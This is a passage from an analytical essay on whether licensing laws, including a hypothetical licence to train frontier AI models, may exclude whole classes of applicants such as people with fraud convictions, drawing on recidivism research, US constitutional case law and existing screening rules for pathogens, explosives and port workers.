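Even if the arithmetic favours exclusion, any of the 470 harmless class members can complain that nobody assessed her individually. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with that. *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* (Munch and Knudsen) quotes Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, under which an official treats someone as an individual if he uses all the relevant information, statistical or otherwise, that is reasonably available to him. By this definition, class screening is acceptable when individual files would be too expensive to obtain, but a law that forbids an official to read a file he already has is not.

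Benjamin Eidelson objects that this reduces the complaint to a general duty to weigh evidence carefully, which a careless weather forecaster could also breach. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) accepts that officials may generalise, but in his view they must respect people's autonomy, roughly their capacity to decide for themselves how to act. On this account, a fraud conviction is a better ground for excluding the founder than her nationality, because it records something she chose to do. But a permanent exclusion lets that one choice outweigh every choice she has made since. A time limit would partly meet this objection.

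Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is the whole explanation, since wrongly imprisoning someone violates her autonomy without obviously ignoring her individuality. They argue that officials should recognise people as agents of the right kind, and that some groups are agents too. This helps when the applicant is a company. An authority that judges a company by one director's conviction may overlook a board that now controls the accounts. If it assesses each director separately, it may miss a habit of concealment that belongs to the company as a whole.

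Schauer's argument that individual assessment also relies on generalisation weakens these claims but does not refute them. An applicant cannot reasonably demand a judgment free of generalisations, but she can ask officials to use the more specific ones that her file makes possible. A better reply is that listening to each applicant does not guarantee an accurate decision. The examiner who was right 80 percent of the time listened to everyone and wrongly refused 1,980 people, while the class rule wrongly refused 470. Some of those extra 1,510 people would surely have given up the interview to get the licence.

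### How well a record predicts harm

The worked example assumes that the authority knows how risky the class is. Researchers have measured this for people with criminal records, mainly because employers and gun sellers check those records.

Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used the records of more than 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980, concentrating on those who were then 16, 18 or 20. For each later year, they calculated the chance of a new arrest among people who had not been arrested again by then. For those first arrested for burglary at 18, that chance fell to the level of the general population of the same age after 3.8 years. It took 7.7 years for those first arrested for robbery at 18, and 8.5 years for those first arrested for robbery at 16.

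The general population includes repeat offenders, so a stricter comparison is with people who had never been arrested. The yearly risk for people first arrested at 18 came within 5 percentage points of the risk for the never-arrested after 4.8 years if the arrest was for a property crime, and after 8 years if it was for a violent crime. That margin is generous, because the yearly risk for people with no arrests was below 3 percent. A small gap remained even after 20 years.

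The property category included fraud and embezzlement, which is encouraging for a founder with ten clean years. But she committed her crime as an adult running a company, while the study followed very young people after an arrest, whether or not a court convicted them. Blumstein and Nakamura expected the periods to be longer for people with convictions, and their data missed arrests in other states. Even so, the results give little support to a lifetime exclusion whose only purpose is to predict crime. Blumstein and Nakamura also noted that American port workers lose access to secure areas for seven years after certain convictions, and that, as far as they knew, this number was not based on any analysis.

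The proportion of future offenders outside the class matters just as much. In *Importance of categories of crime for predicting future violent crime*, Shev, Wright and colleagues (2023) followed 79,678 people who legally bought handguns in California in 2001, until the end of 2013 at the latest. Just under 17 percent had a criminal record. Police later arrested 2.8 percent of the buyers with clean records for murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault, compared with 11.7 percent of those with an earlier arrest for aggravated assault. Buyers with that earlier arrest were about four times as likely to be arrested for one of these crimes, though 88 percent of them were not arrested for any of them during the study.

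The highest rate of later arrest for any kind of earlier offence was 12.5 percent. Even if every buyer with a record had reoffended at that rate, buyers with clean records would still have accounted for about half of the later arrests, because there were five times as many of them. California had already barred many of the riskiest people from buying guns, so the study probably understates how well a record can predict later arrest. The study still resembles the example, in which most of the danger lies outside the class.

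A high relative risk can mislead a legislature when the absolute risk is low. Schleimer, Ross and Rowhani-Rahbar (2025), in *Association of prior criminal charges and convictions*, compared people in Washington State who faced a violent misdemeanour charge with people who had committed an infraction such as speeding. The first group was about 45 times as likely to face a later charge for serious violence, but only 2,934 of its 63,228 members did, or less than 5 percent. This percentage is the figure to use in the formula, although anyone lobbying for an exclusion would quote the relative risk.

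None of these three studies measured whether refusing people prevents harm. *Effectiveness of Denial of Handgun Purchase by Violent Misdemeanants* (Wintemute, Wright and colleagues, 2002) came closer by studying a change in the law. In 1991 California began to refuse handguns to people convicted of certain violent misdemeanours in the previous ten years. The researchers compared 986 people aged 21 to 34 whom the state refused that year with 787 people who had similar convictions and had bought handguns in 1989 or 1990.

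Over three years, police arrested 31.9 percent of the refused group and 34.4 percent of the buyers for a new crime. After adjusting for age, sex and criminal history, Wintemute and colleagues found that buyers had a 29 percent higher rate of arrest for gun or violent crimes than the refused group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 60 percent. Arrests for other crimes did not clearly differ, which makes it less likely that the buyers were more prone to crime to begin with. But the two groups applied in different years and were not randomly assigned.

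Refusal was associated with a rate of gun and violent crime about 22 percent lower. The other 78 percent of the crime still happened, presumably because a refused buyer can use another weapon or get a gun elsewhere. The formula holds only if refusal prevents all of the harm. If refusal prevents only a share e, it is worthwhile when p/(1 − p) exceeds B/(eH). With e at 0.22 and the harm at 50 times the benefit, the threshold rises from 1/50 to about 1/11. The class in the example has odds of about 1/16, which is below the new threshold, so the authority should license it.

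Getting 100,000 chips elsewhere would be much harder for a refused AI developer than getting a gun elsewhere is for a refused buyer, so e could be higher for a training licence. But e could also be close to zero if the founder sells her shares and the company applies again.

### When there are only a few dozen applicants

These studies counted hundreds or thousands of people, while a licence to train frontier models might attract 40 applicants. If the example's percentages held, two of the 40 would belong to the class. The chance that none of the 40 was dangerous would be two in three, and the chance that both members of the class were harmless would be 88 percent. The small numbers would not matter if the authority knew that the class carried a 6 percent risk, because the formula gives the same answer for two applicants as for 500.

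But it cannot learn that figure from so few cases. Suppose both developers in the class have trained models for years without causing serious harm. If each had carried a 78 percent risk, they would still have produced that clean record about one time in twenty. If one of them then caused a disaster, the observed rate would jump from zero to 50 percent. Even among nearly 80,000 handgun buyers, Shev and colleagues found only 42 with an earlier arrest for arson. Five of them, just under 12 percent, were later arrested for serious violence, and a group that small is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 5 to 25 percent.

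The authority cannot simply apply a rate from a larger population either. Rearrests among New York teenagers are very weak evidence of whether a company with a convicted director will build a dangerous model. People who raise half a billion dollars despite a fraud conviction are an unusual group. They may have satisfied careful investors or be exceptionally good at deceiving them. Developers also copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so 40 companies do not provide 40 independent observations.

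The benefit side of the formula also changes when there are few applicants. If an authority refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants, the rest can usually supply what the refused applicants would have. If it refuses one of five leading developers, the public's loss depends heavily on which company it is.

With only a few dozen applicants, a regulator could afford to review every file in full, but its examiners could still be guessing which applicants would cause a disaster. Examiners improve by finding out which of their predictions were wrong, and with so few applicants and such rare disasters, they would hardly ever find out.

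A legislature could instead defend excluding a class by explaining how its members would cause harm. If a foreign government can order a company it controls to hand over its model weights, the danger is clear without data from many such companies. Someone must still establish that the government has that power and that nothing effective prevents its use. With so few applicants, officials could check both points for each company.

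## Due process and equal protection for excluded applicants

An authority with only 40 applicants could hold a hearing on whether each one is dangerous, but the United States Constitution seldom requires this unless the applicant can invoke a special right such as free speech or gun ownership. Other applicants must rely on two general guarantees, due process and equal protection. The Due Process Clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts interpret this mainly as a requirement of fair procedure, usually notice and some kind of hearing. Under "substantive" due process, they also strike down a few laws that no procedure could make fair. Equal protection limits how governments may sort people into groups.

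In practice, procedural due process gives very little to the founder with the ten-year-old fraud conviction, even though she wants a hearing and it looks like the guarantee she needs.

### A conviction as proof of bad character

In 1878 a court in Brooklyn convicted a doctor named Hawker of performing an abortion and sentenced him to ten years in prison. New York later made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to practise medicine. In 1896 Hawker treated a patient, and the state prosecuted him and fined him $250. He argued that the new law punished him a second time for the old crime, which the Constitution forbids.

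The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hawker v. New York* (1898) replied that the law set a qualification for doctors and did not punish anyone. A state may require good character of doctors as well as learning, and it may decide what evidence of character to accept. Justice Brewer wrote, "It is not, as a rule, the good people who commit crime." He conceded that a criminal may reform, but held that the legislature could make "a rule of universal application" and that nobody could then contest whether the rule fit a particular person.

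Justice Harlan, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the law covered every felony, however old and however remote from medicine, and that Hawker might have become "a new man in point of character". Even a pardon would not have let him practise. Harlan was surely right that the rule would catch some good doctors. The state's own lawyers had collected laws from elsewhere which showed that a legislature could manage without such a rule. Medical boards in Colorado and Vermont had discretion over doctors with convictions, as did Britain's General Medical Council. Brewer answered that legislatures, not courts, choose between such tests. The one limit he set was that a state cannot treat as conclusive a fact that has no relation to character.

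In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar limit, holding that any qualification "must have a rational connection with the applicant's fitness or capacity" to practise law. New Mexico's bar examiners had refused to let Rudolph Schware sit the examination because he had used false names, had been arrested several times and had belonged to the Communist Party until 1940. He had used an Italian name in the 1930s to get work from employers who turned away Jews, and none of his arrests had led to a trial. He had since served in the army and put himself through law school, and his professors and fellow students wrote to the board about his character. The board called no witnesses. The Court held that nothing in the record justified finding him unfit.

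A lawyer for the founder would cite *Schware*, but New Mexico had no excluded class. Its rule required good moral character at the time of application, so Schware's recent life was relevant, whereas New York's rule in *Hawker* depended only on whether he had a conviction. Justice Frankfurter came closer to criticising class rules when he wrote separately that the facts of history "bar the presumption, let alone an irrebuttable presumption" that young people who joined the Communist Party in the Depression had bad characters. But joining a lawful party is very different from defrauding investors, and a fraud conviction is obviously relevant to a licence that depends on honest reports. A company refused a licence because a director was once convicted of possessing marijuana could make a much stronger argument from *Schware*, though it would still have to overcome *Hawker*, which let New York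 count every felony.

### The irrebuttable-presumption cases

In the early 1970s the Court seemed ready to give people like the founder the hearing they wanted. The first case concerned Bell, a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. A five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Bell had no insurance, so under Georgia law he would lose his driving licence and registration unless he deposited that sum. He asked for a hearing and offered evidence that the accident was not his fault, but officials refused to consider it.

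In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that before Georgia suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident, it had to give him a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility of a judgment against him. Georgia argued that fault was irrelevant to its scheme. The Court assumed that this argument would have succeeded if it were true, but said that it looked to "substance, not to bare form". Under the same statute, a driver kept his licence if a court found him not liable or the injured person released him from liability. Because the statute made liability relevant to suspension, Georgia could not exclude the issue from the hearing.

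Connecticut charged higher university fees to students from other states. It classified a married student by her address when she applied, and a single student as a non-resident if she had lived elsewhere at any point in the previous year. The classification lasted as long as she stayed enrolled, even if she had settled in the state for good. In *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule because the presumption of non-residence was "not necessarily or universally true in fact" and the state had other reasonable ways to find out where a student really lived. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. LaFleur* (1974), the Court used the same reasoning against school boards that made pregnant teachers take unpaid leave four or five months before the birth. The boards had presumed every pregnant teacher unfit for work from that date without asking her doctor.

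Applied literally, this test would invalidate nearly every excluded class. The 470 harmless applicants in the earlier example would each be entitled to show that they were not dangerous, so the authority would have to review all 500 members individually. A minimum driving age would also fail, because some 15-year-olds drive well.

The Court drew back within two years, in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975). Social Security law denied survivors' benefits to a widow who had married less than nine months before her husband's death, because Congress wanted to discourage sham marriages. Mrs Salfi's husband had died about six months after the wedding, and apparently neither of them had expected it. The Court refused to let her prove that the marriage was genuine, reasoning that Congress could reasonably prefer a fixed period to thousands of inquiries into why people had married.

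The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Elkins v. Moreno* (1978) that *Salfi* limited *Vlandis* to cases in which a state purports to care about a fact, such as where someone lives, but denies that person the chance to present evidence that clearly bears on it. *LaFleur* remains a stronger precedent on the freedom to have children than on presumptions.

The founder's case therefore depends largely on where the statute mentions trustworthiness. If it licenses only "trustworthy" owners and then deems anyone with a fraud conviction untrustworthy, she has an argument under *Vlandis*, though a weak one, since the New York law in *Hawker* amounted to the same thing. If the statute just bars people with fraud convictions, and trustworthiness appears only in the committee report as the reason, her case looks like *Salfi*. Mrs Salfi had no right to prove that her marriage was real, even though Congress's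 concern about sham marriages was well known.

### When a hearing would decide nothing

The clearest modern statement of the rule comes from a case about a public register rather than licensing. Connecticut ran a website listing the names, addresses and photographs of people convicted of sexual offences. Officials stated on its first page that they had not assessed whether anyone listed was currently dangerous. A man on the register, suing as John Doe, said that he was not dangerous and wanted a hearing to prove it. The federal appeals court agreed that he should have one.

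In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse a ruling in Doe's favor. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion assumed, without deciding, that the state's sex offender register deprived Doe of some liberty. It held that he still had no right to a hearing, because Connecticut had decided to publish every sex offender's details, "currently dangerous or not". Only the conviction mattered under the statute, and Doe had already had a full opportunity to contest that at trial. A hearing on anything else would be a "bootless exercise".

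Justice Scalia added, by analogy, that a state may forbid anyone under 16 to drive, and that a 15-year-old then has no right to a hearing to show that he drives safely.

This reasoning lets a legislature avoid hearings by drafting a harsher law. Suppose one bill bars anyone with a fraud conviction "who is likely to deceive the authority", and a second bill leaves out those last seven words. The second bill excludes everyone the first one does and many harmless people as well. Yet only the first bill entitles a founder with a fraud conviction to be heard on whether she is likely to deceive the authority.

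*Bell* limits this, because a legislature cannot declare a fact irrelevant and then use it elsewhere in the same statute. If an AI licensing law made the conviction decisive but restored the licence of anyone who proved herself safe, safety would be relevant, and the authority would have to hear evidence on it fairly. This rule protects applicants against sloppy or evasive drafting but not against a statute that is harsh throughout, and it may even discourage a cautious legislature from adding a waiver.

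Defenders of *Doe* reasonably reply that a hearing exists to apply a law correctly, and an official who correctly applies a flat exclusion must refuse the founder even if she fully convinces him that she is harmless. A court that ordered him to license her would be removing harmless people from the excluded class, and it would need a constitutional reason why the legislature may not include them. On this view, she objects to the class itself and should challenge it directly.

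The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether the substance of Connecticut's registration law violated due process, because Doe had expressly given up that claim. Justices Souter and Ginsburg pointed out that he might also have had an equal protection claim. Connecticut let judges exempt certain offenders after finding that public safety did not require registration, which undercut the state's argument that courts could not tell who needed to be listed. It was therefore unclear why a 19-year-old who had consensual sex with a 16-year-old should have no chance of an exemption.

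The reply seems logically right, but it helps excluded applicants less than it appears to. An applicant who wins a procedural claim gets a hearing, where she may then win on the evidence. If she instead challenges the exclusion of a class, such as people with fraud convictions, the court applies rational basis review, under which very few challengers win.

*Doe* also depends on the disqualifying fact already being settled. A criminal court has established that the founder committed fraud. But if a statute barred developers that "concealed a serious safety incident" or were controlled by a foreign government, no court would have tested that fact before the authority relied on it. The company could demand a fair chance to dispute the concealment or control, but it could not argue that either was harmless.

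### First licences and existing ones

A person can claim a hearing under these clauses only if she first shows that the government is taking liberty or property from her. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks to AI regulation, describes how the Supreme Court applied this rule in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year contract, which the university declined to renew without giving a reason. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to the job, and his contract entitled him to only one year.

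A first-time applicant under a may-issue law is in much the same position, because the official may refuse her and she can only hope for a licence. Under a shall-issue law she can argue that meeting the conditions entitles her to the licence, but this is not settled. The Court remarked in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) that it had never held that applicants for benefits, as opposed to people already receiving them, have an entitlement that due process protects.

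Occupations are a partial exception. In *Willner v. Committee on Character* (1963) the Court required a hearing for a man whom New York had refused to admit to the bar because of doubts about his character. *Roth* recognised that a person has a liberty interest if the government labels her dishonest or shuts her out of her line of work. The founder could make this argument more easily than her company, since older cases treat this sort of liberty as belonging to human beings. But *Doe* would limit her hearing to the facts that the statute made relevant.

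A licence holder has stronger due process protection than an applicant. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Bell* that once a state has issued a licence, keeping it "may become essential in the pursuit of a livelihood". It added that Georgia could have refused licences from the start to every motorist without insurance or security. Revocation would harm a frontier developer much more than an initial refusal. A company refused before training loses its planning costs and the chance to build the model. If the authority revokes its licence on day 60 of a 120-day run, the company may already have spent several hundred million dollars on a model it can no longer finish.

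How much procedure such a developer should get depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits on the strength of medical reports and written answers, with a full hearing available only afterwards, and the Court held that this was enough. It told judges to weigh three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
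- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The founder's interest is strong, but the second factor weighs against her if the authority need only check a court record. A letter telling her which conviction the authority has found, with time to dispute the record, would prevent most mistakes. A finding of foreign control is more complicated because it may depend on shareholder agreements and loans that officials have misread. A hearing with documents and witnesses could change the result in such a case.

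*Dixon v. Love* (1977) applied the balance to a mechanical rule. Illinois had revoked a truck driver's licence because of his record of traffic offences and offered a hearing only afterwards, on request. A lower court, relying on *Bell*, ruled that the hearing must come first, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The driver had been able to contest each traffic conviction at the time, so a further hearing before the revocation would have caught few errors. A licensed developer that fell into an excluded class because a court had just convicted its chief executive would probably also have no right to a hearing before losing its licence.

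### The methadone case

*New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979) shows how much imprecision equal protection allows. The Authority ran the subway and some bus lines, with about 47,000 employees. It refused to employ anyone who took methadone, a synthetic narcotic that doctors prescribe to treat heroin addiction. About 40,000 New Yorkers were receiving it. The ban covered every job, including cleaners and office staff, and the Authority's medical director had never granted an exception.

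Carl Beazer started at the New York City Transit Authority as a subway car cleaner in 1960 and rose to towerman. The Authority dismissed him in November 1971, six months after he began methadone treatment. *Beazer v. New York City Transit Authority* (S.D.N.Y. 1975) reports that the Authority's own disciplinary board had found he was doing his job competently at the time. He later became a division chief at a company that employed methadone patients to maintain buildings, and he stopped taking methadone in 1973. Another plaintiff, Francisco Diaz, had held one sheet-metal job for over a decade, though his clinic's notes recorded suspected use of illicit drugs and alcohol.

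The evidence at trial was so one-sided that it worried the judge. The plaintiffs had produced an impressive group of experts and laboratory tests, while the Authority's one outside expert knew little about methadone treatment. After six days the judge asked for more witnesses, and the trial ran for another nine. The District Court then found that oral methadone, taken in steady doses, produces no high and lets a former addict function normally. It also found that many patients were as fit for work as anyone else, and that an employer could identify the fit ones with much the same checks it used on other applicants.

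Some of the evidence counted against the methadone patients. Doctors at one large programme testified that a quarter of the patients who had been in treatment for a year or more still used illicit drugs, and at least a third of all methadone patients were clearly unemployable. Beazer himself had been addicted to heroin for nearly all of his 11 years at the Authority, including five as a towerman, which suggests that supervisors could not be relied on to notice. The judge allowed for this by letting the Authority keep methadone patients out of dangerous jobs and require a year of successful treatment before considering them for other jobs.

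The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, with six justices upholding the ban on current patients. Justice Stevens wrote that any narrower rule would probably be less precise than total exclusion and would certainly cost more. The Authority would have to collect and verify reports from many clinics, some of them unreliable, and then monitor the people it hired. The risk of relapse had no clear end point, so the Authority could reasonably wait until treatment was over before hiring someone. Stevens was willing to assume that the rule was broader than necessary and "probably unwise", but he thought those were questions of personnel policy, not equal protection.

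He put the burden of proof on the patients, who had not shown that the Authority could screen out those who were unsuitable as cheaply and effectively without the ban. The Court also rejected their claim of racial discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because it considered the statistics weak and the rule job-related. In a footnote, it dismissed the trial judge's view that the ban was an irrebuttable presumption, an argument the patients had already dropped.

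Justice White, joined by Justice Marshall, thought that the failures of some patients could not justify excluding those who had succeeded for a year. He relied on the trial court's findings that employers could identify the successful patients and that those patients posed no more risk than the average applicant. He also noted that the Authority did not impose blanket bans on former alcoholics, people with criminal records or people taking tranquillisers.

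The arithmetic used earlier supports White for the safer jobs. If a quarter of the long-term patients still had a drug problem, refusing them all made sense only if a bad hire did more than three times as much harm as a good one did good. That is plausible for a train driver but not for a car cleaner. The calculation also assumes that the Authority could not tell which patients still had a drug problem, but the trial court had found that it could.

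The majority had a stronger point about who should decide, since the Constitution does not authorize judges to make a subway's personnel decisions. But Stevens also wrote that the rule did not single out a class with "some unpopular trait or affiliation", which is hard to accept when the class was recovering heroin addicts in 1970s New York.

The founder can draw on a question that *Beazer* left open. The Court ruled only on people still taking methadone, and it remarked that a ban on all former users "would be harder to justify". Justice Powell, who agreed with the majority about current patients, would have struck down an absolute bar on people who had successfully finished treatment. A ten-year-old conviction is likewise in the past. Lower courts have occasionally been receptive to this kind of argument. In *Smith v. Fussenich* (1977), two years before *Beazer*, a federal court in Connecticut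 struck down a law that barred everyone with a felony conviction from private detective and security work. However, a ban confined to fraud is much easier to defend than a ban on all felonies.

An excluded applicant would gain little by showing that an AI licensing authority has only a few dozen files to read. The Transit Authority hired about 3,000 people a year, so it could reasonably object to the cost of checking each one. But as Mark and Scher explain, a court applying the rational basis test accepts any conceivable justification, whether or not the legislature had it in mind. Government lawyers could argue instead that individual judgments of honesty are unreliable, or that applicants deserve to know in advance where they stand.

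An applicant who believes that officials have singled her out can bring a "class-of-one" claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village refused to connect Grace Olech's house to the water supply unless she gave it a 33-foot strip across her land, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court held that she could sue without belonging to any disfavoured group if the village had deliberately treated her differently from similar people with no rational basis. The decision let her case proceed without determining whether her allegations were true. A founder with a criminal conviction could use this theory if the authority refused her a licence but granted one to another company whose director had the same conviction. She could not use it to challenge an exclusion that officials applied to everyone in the class.

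### Mark and Scher on licensing AI models

Mark and Scher conclude that neither due process nor equal protection is much of an obstacle to a federal licensing scheme for AI. Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. They think there is no fundamental right to technological innovation and that a court is highly unlikely to overturn the refusal of a license on equal protection grounds. They advise regulators to keep records of a developer's non-compliance in case the developer brings a class-of-one claim. They are slightly more concerned about procedure, and want the statute to specify when a developer acquires an entitlement. They expect a hearing before any revocation except in an emergency, and support that exception with old cases on the seizure of diseased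 food.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) describes the substantive due process and equal protection obstacles as "minimal". In a note on the paper, the Institute warns that the subject is outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis a starting point.

Their conclusion is sound for the schemes they discuss, in which officials approve or reject models. They do not consider a law that rejects applicants for belonging to an excluded class, and their chapter on these clauses draws on *Bell*, *Mathews* and *Roth* but does not mention *Hawker*, *Doe* or *Beazer*. The omitted cases mostly strengthen their conclusion. If an authority must decide whether a model is dangerous, a licensed developer facing revocation can insist on being heard on that question. An applicant cannot do so if the authority only looks up convictions, because danger is then irrelevant to the decision.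 The Constitution therefore requires less procedure for excluding the founder than for revoking the licence of a model that has failed its tests.

Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has any protected interest before its model exists. They may be right about property, but they overlook a person's liberty to follow her occupation. They also suggest that licences should lapse unless renewed, so that no developer acquires an indefinite entitlement. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, if a licence covers a continuing activity and the holder applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency makes its final decision. The Act also generally requires an agency to give the holder written notice and a chance to put things right before it begins proceedings to revoke a licence, with exceptions for wilful violations and public safety. Congress could exempt AI licences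 from both rules, but it would have to do so expressly.

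## Waivers, time limits and appeals in existing screening laws

The Constitution rarely requires a waiver, but Congress has often provided one. The federal rules on explosives, ports and banks let at least some members of an excluded class ask for individual review, while the rules on dangerous pathogens do not. These four regimes mostly exclude individuals, whereas the laws on nuclear reactors and telecommunications exclude companies for foreign ownership. The founder with the ten-year-old fraud conviction would be permanently barred from handling anthrax, but she could ask for permission to handle dynamite and could probably already work at a port or a bank.

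### Dangerous pathogens

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, such as the anthrax bacterium and ricin. To hold them, a laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run jointly. Much of this regime is an activity licence, which requires laboratories to meet safety and security standards. In 2024 the programme had 230 registered institutions, and inspectors made 196 visits. Certain experiments, such as making some pathogens resistant to drugs, need separate approval regardless of who does them.

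Federal law screens people who work with select agents by class. Section 175b of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, for a "restricted person" to possess a select agent outside authorised government work. The definition covers anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, even if the sentence was only probation. It also covers people under indictment for such a crime, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people unlawfully in the country, people with a dishonourable discharge, and anyone whom an authority has ever committed to a mental institution. The remaining categories, which concern terrorism, include members of terrorist organisations and, unless they are permanent residents, nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. A visa holder from a listed country is therefore no longer restricted on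 this ground once she becomes a permanent resident.

The screening starts when the laboratory decides that a worker has a legitimate need to handle the agents and sends her name to the government. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* explains that she fills in a form, a laboratory official signs it, and the laboratory sends it to the FBI with two fingerprint cards. According to the FBI, its analysts search criminal, immigration and national security databases and decide whether she meets the definition. The health or agriculture department then denies access or grants it for at most three years.

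Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the Attorney General searches the databases for the "sole purpose" of finding out whether she falls into a listed category. Nobody estimates how risky she is, although the check is officially called a "security risk assessment". Officials must also check the individual who owns or controls a company that wants to register, so the founder's conviction could count against a biotechnology company she controlled, even if she never entered the laboratory.

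Officials must refuse access to a worker who is a restricted person. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* also lists grounds on which they may refuse. One is that a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects her of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent group, or of being an agent of a foreign power. So officials may admit a scientist whom the FBI suspects of terrorism but not one with a conviction for defrauding investors in her twenties. This hardly reflects how dangerous the two scientists are, though Congress may have drawn the distinction because a conviction is more certain than a suspicion.

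Officials may also refuse anyone access if they determine that refusal is necessary to protect public health and safety, which is much closer to a finding of individual dangerousness. Congress did not include this ground in its list of reasons for limiting access. The agencies can cite their general power to regulate possession to protect public health, but since *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself whether that power authorizes these refusals.

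The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* gives a scientist who loses her access 180 days to appeal in writing, stating the facts she relies on, and she can then go to court. Both the department and the court may consider secret evidence if disclosing it could compromise national security or an investigation, though the court can order the government to give her a summary. An appeal would not help the founder, because she admits the conviction and, as in *Doe*, the conviction is the only relevant fact. The rules contain no waiver, and even a sympathetic official could not grant one, because the founder would still commit a crime by possessing the agents.

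The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. During that year it granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people as restricted persons, or one refusal for every 234 approvals. Of those 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment and one fell into the mental health category. Four of them appealed, and none succeeded. Annual refusals from 2015 to 2023 ranged from 10 to 30.

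The programme refused nobody that year under the terrorism categories, although the screening is mainly meant to prevent bioterrorism. These figures probably understate the list's effect, because a laboratory has little reason to nominate someone it knows is a restricted person, and a student with a conviction may choose another field.

Refusals are so few that officials could review each one in depth, so the lack of a waiver is hard to justify by the cost of review. The potential harm is a better justification. In the earlier worked example, if safeguards have reduced the expected harm to 100 times the benefit, the authority should refuse anyone whose odds of being dangerous are above 1/100. After an examiner who is right 80 percent of the time clears a class member, her odds are still about 1/63, so granting her a waiver would be a mistake.

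But if the examiner is right 90 percent of the time, the odds for the class members she clears fall to about 1/141, and the authority should offer a waiver. So the argument for a flat exclusion depends on how accurate examiners are, which is very hard to measure when the harm is so rare.

A list based mainly on official records also misses insiders whose records are clean. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist with authorised access to anthrax, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He had no criminal conviction, and he died before any trial. In 2012 the government began requiring laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess each worker's suitability before granting access and regularly afterwards. About half of the registered institutions held such agents in 2024. Their workers are now assessed individually as well as screened under the class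 rule, but a restricted person cannot gain access through a good assessment from an employer.

Congress last changed the definition of a restricted person in 2004, according to the code as published in September 2025. The access regulation in force in August 2026 dated from 2017.

### Drug users and the Second Amendment

*Hemani* also concerned unlawful drug users, but the gun owner in that case won by relying on the Second Amendment right to keep guns. A microbiologist who smokes marijuana could not simply rely on that decision, because nobody has a comparable right to possess anthrax.

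A court would ask only whether her exclusion was rational, and *Beazer* makes that easy for the government to show. The Supreme Court there let a transit authority refuse to hire methadone patients, even to clean subway cars, so Congress can surely keep drug users away from anthrax. She could fairly reply that smoking marijuana is very weak evidence of an interest in bioterrorism. The government would then cite the risk of accidents or blackmail, which would probably be enough to uphold the exclusion.

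Explosives law also excludes unlawful drug users, and a challenger there has a slightly better argument because antique guns use black powder. The issue should seldom arise, however, because Congress has exempted up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder for sporting, recreational or cultural use in such guns.

### Explosives

The explosives rules, in sections 842 to 845 of title 18, bar much the same people as the pathogen rules but treat foreigners differently, excluding most non-citizens who are not permanent residents. This is a shall-issue law, so the Attorney General must issue a licence or permit to an applicant who meets the listed conditions. Neither the people who direct the company nor the employees who will handle explosives may belong to an excluded class. Other conditions concern the activity, such as safe storage.

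The founder's conviction would exclude her here as well, but section 845 lets her apply for relief. The Attorney General may grant it if, after considering her record, her reputation and the circumstances of her exclusion, he concludes that she is unlikely to endanger public safety and that relief would not be contrary to the public interest. If he refuses a licence, the applicant can demand a hearing and then seek review in a federal appeals court.

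A licence holder who is indicted or convicted while in business can keep operating until the government decides an application for relief. A frontier developer would want such a rule if its chief executive were convicted during a training run. After *Dixon v. Love*, it could not rely on the Constitution to delay the loss of its licence, but Congress could let the run continue while officials considered whether the conviction mattered. The risk is that a dangerous person would control the finished model.

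### Port workers

Anyone who needs to enter the secure areas of American ports without an escort must have a Transportation Worker Identification Credential. About 2.3 million people had one in December 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026). The credential costs a new applicant $124 and generally lasts five years, during which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) keeps checking the holder's record.

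TSA's *Disqualifying Offenses and Other Factors* lists some felonies as permanently disqualifying, including treason, murder and crimes involving explosives. Others, including robbery, bribery and most kinds of fraud, disqualify an applicant for seven years after conviction or five years after release from prison, whichever ends later. The founder's fraud conviction would therefore probably no longer disqualify her. But TSA may also refuse someone who has spent more than 365 consecutive days in prison, so a long sentence could still count against her.

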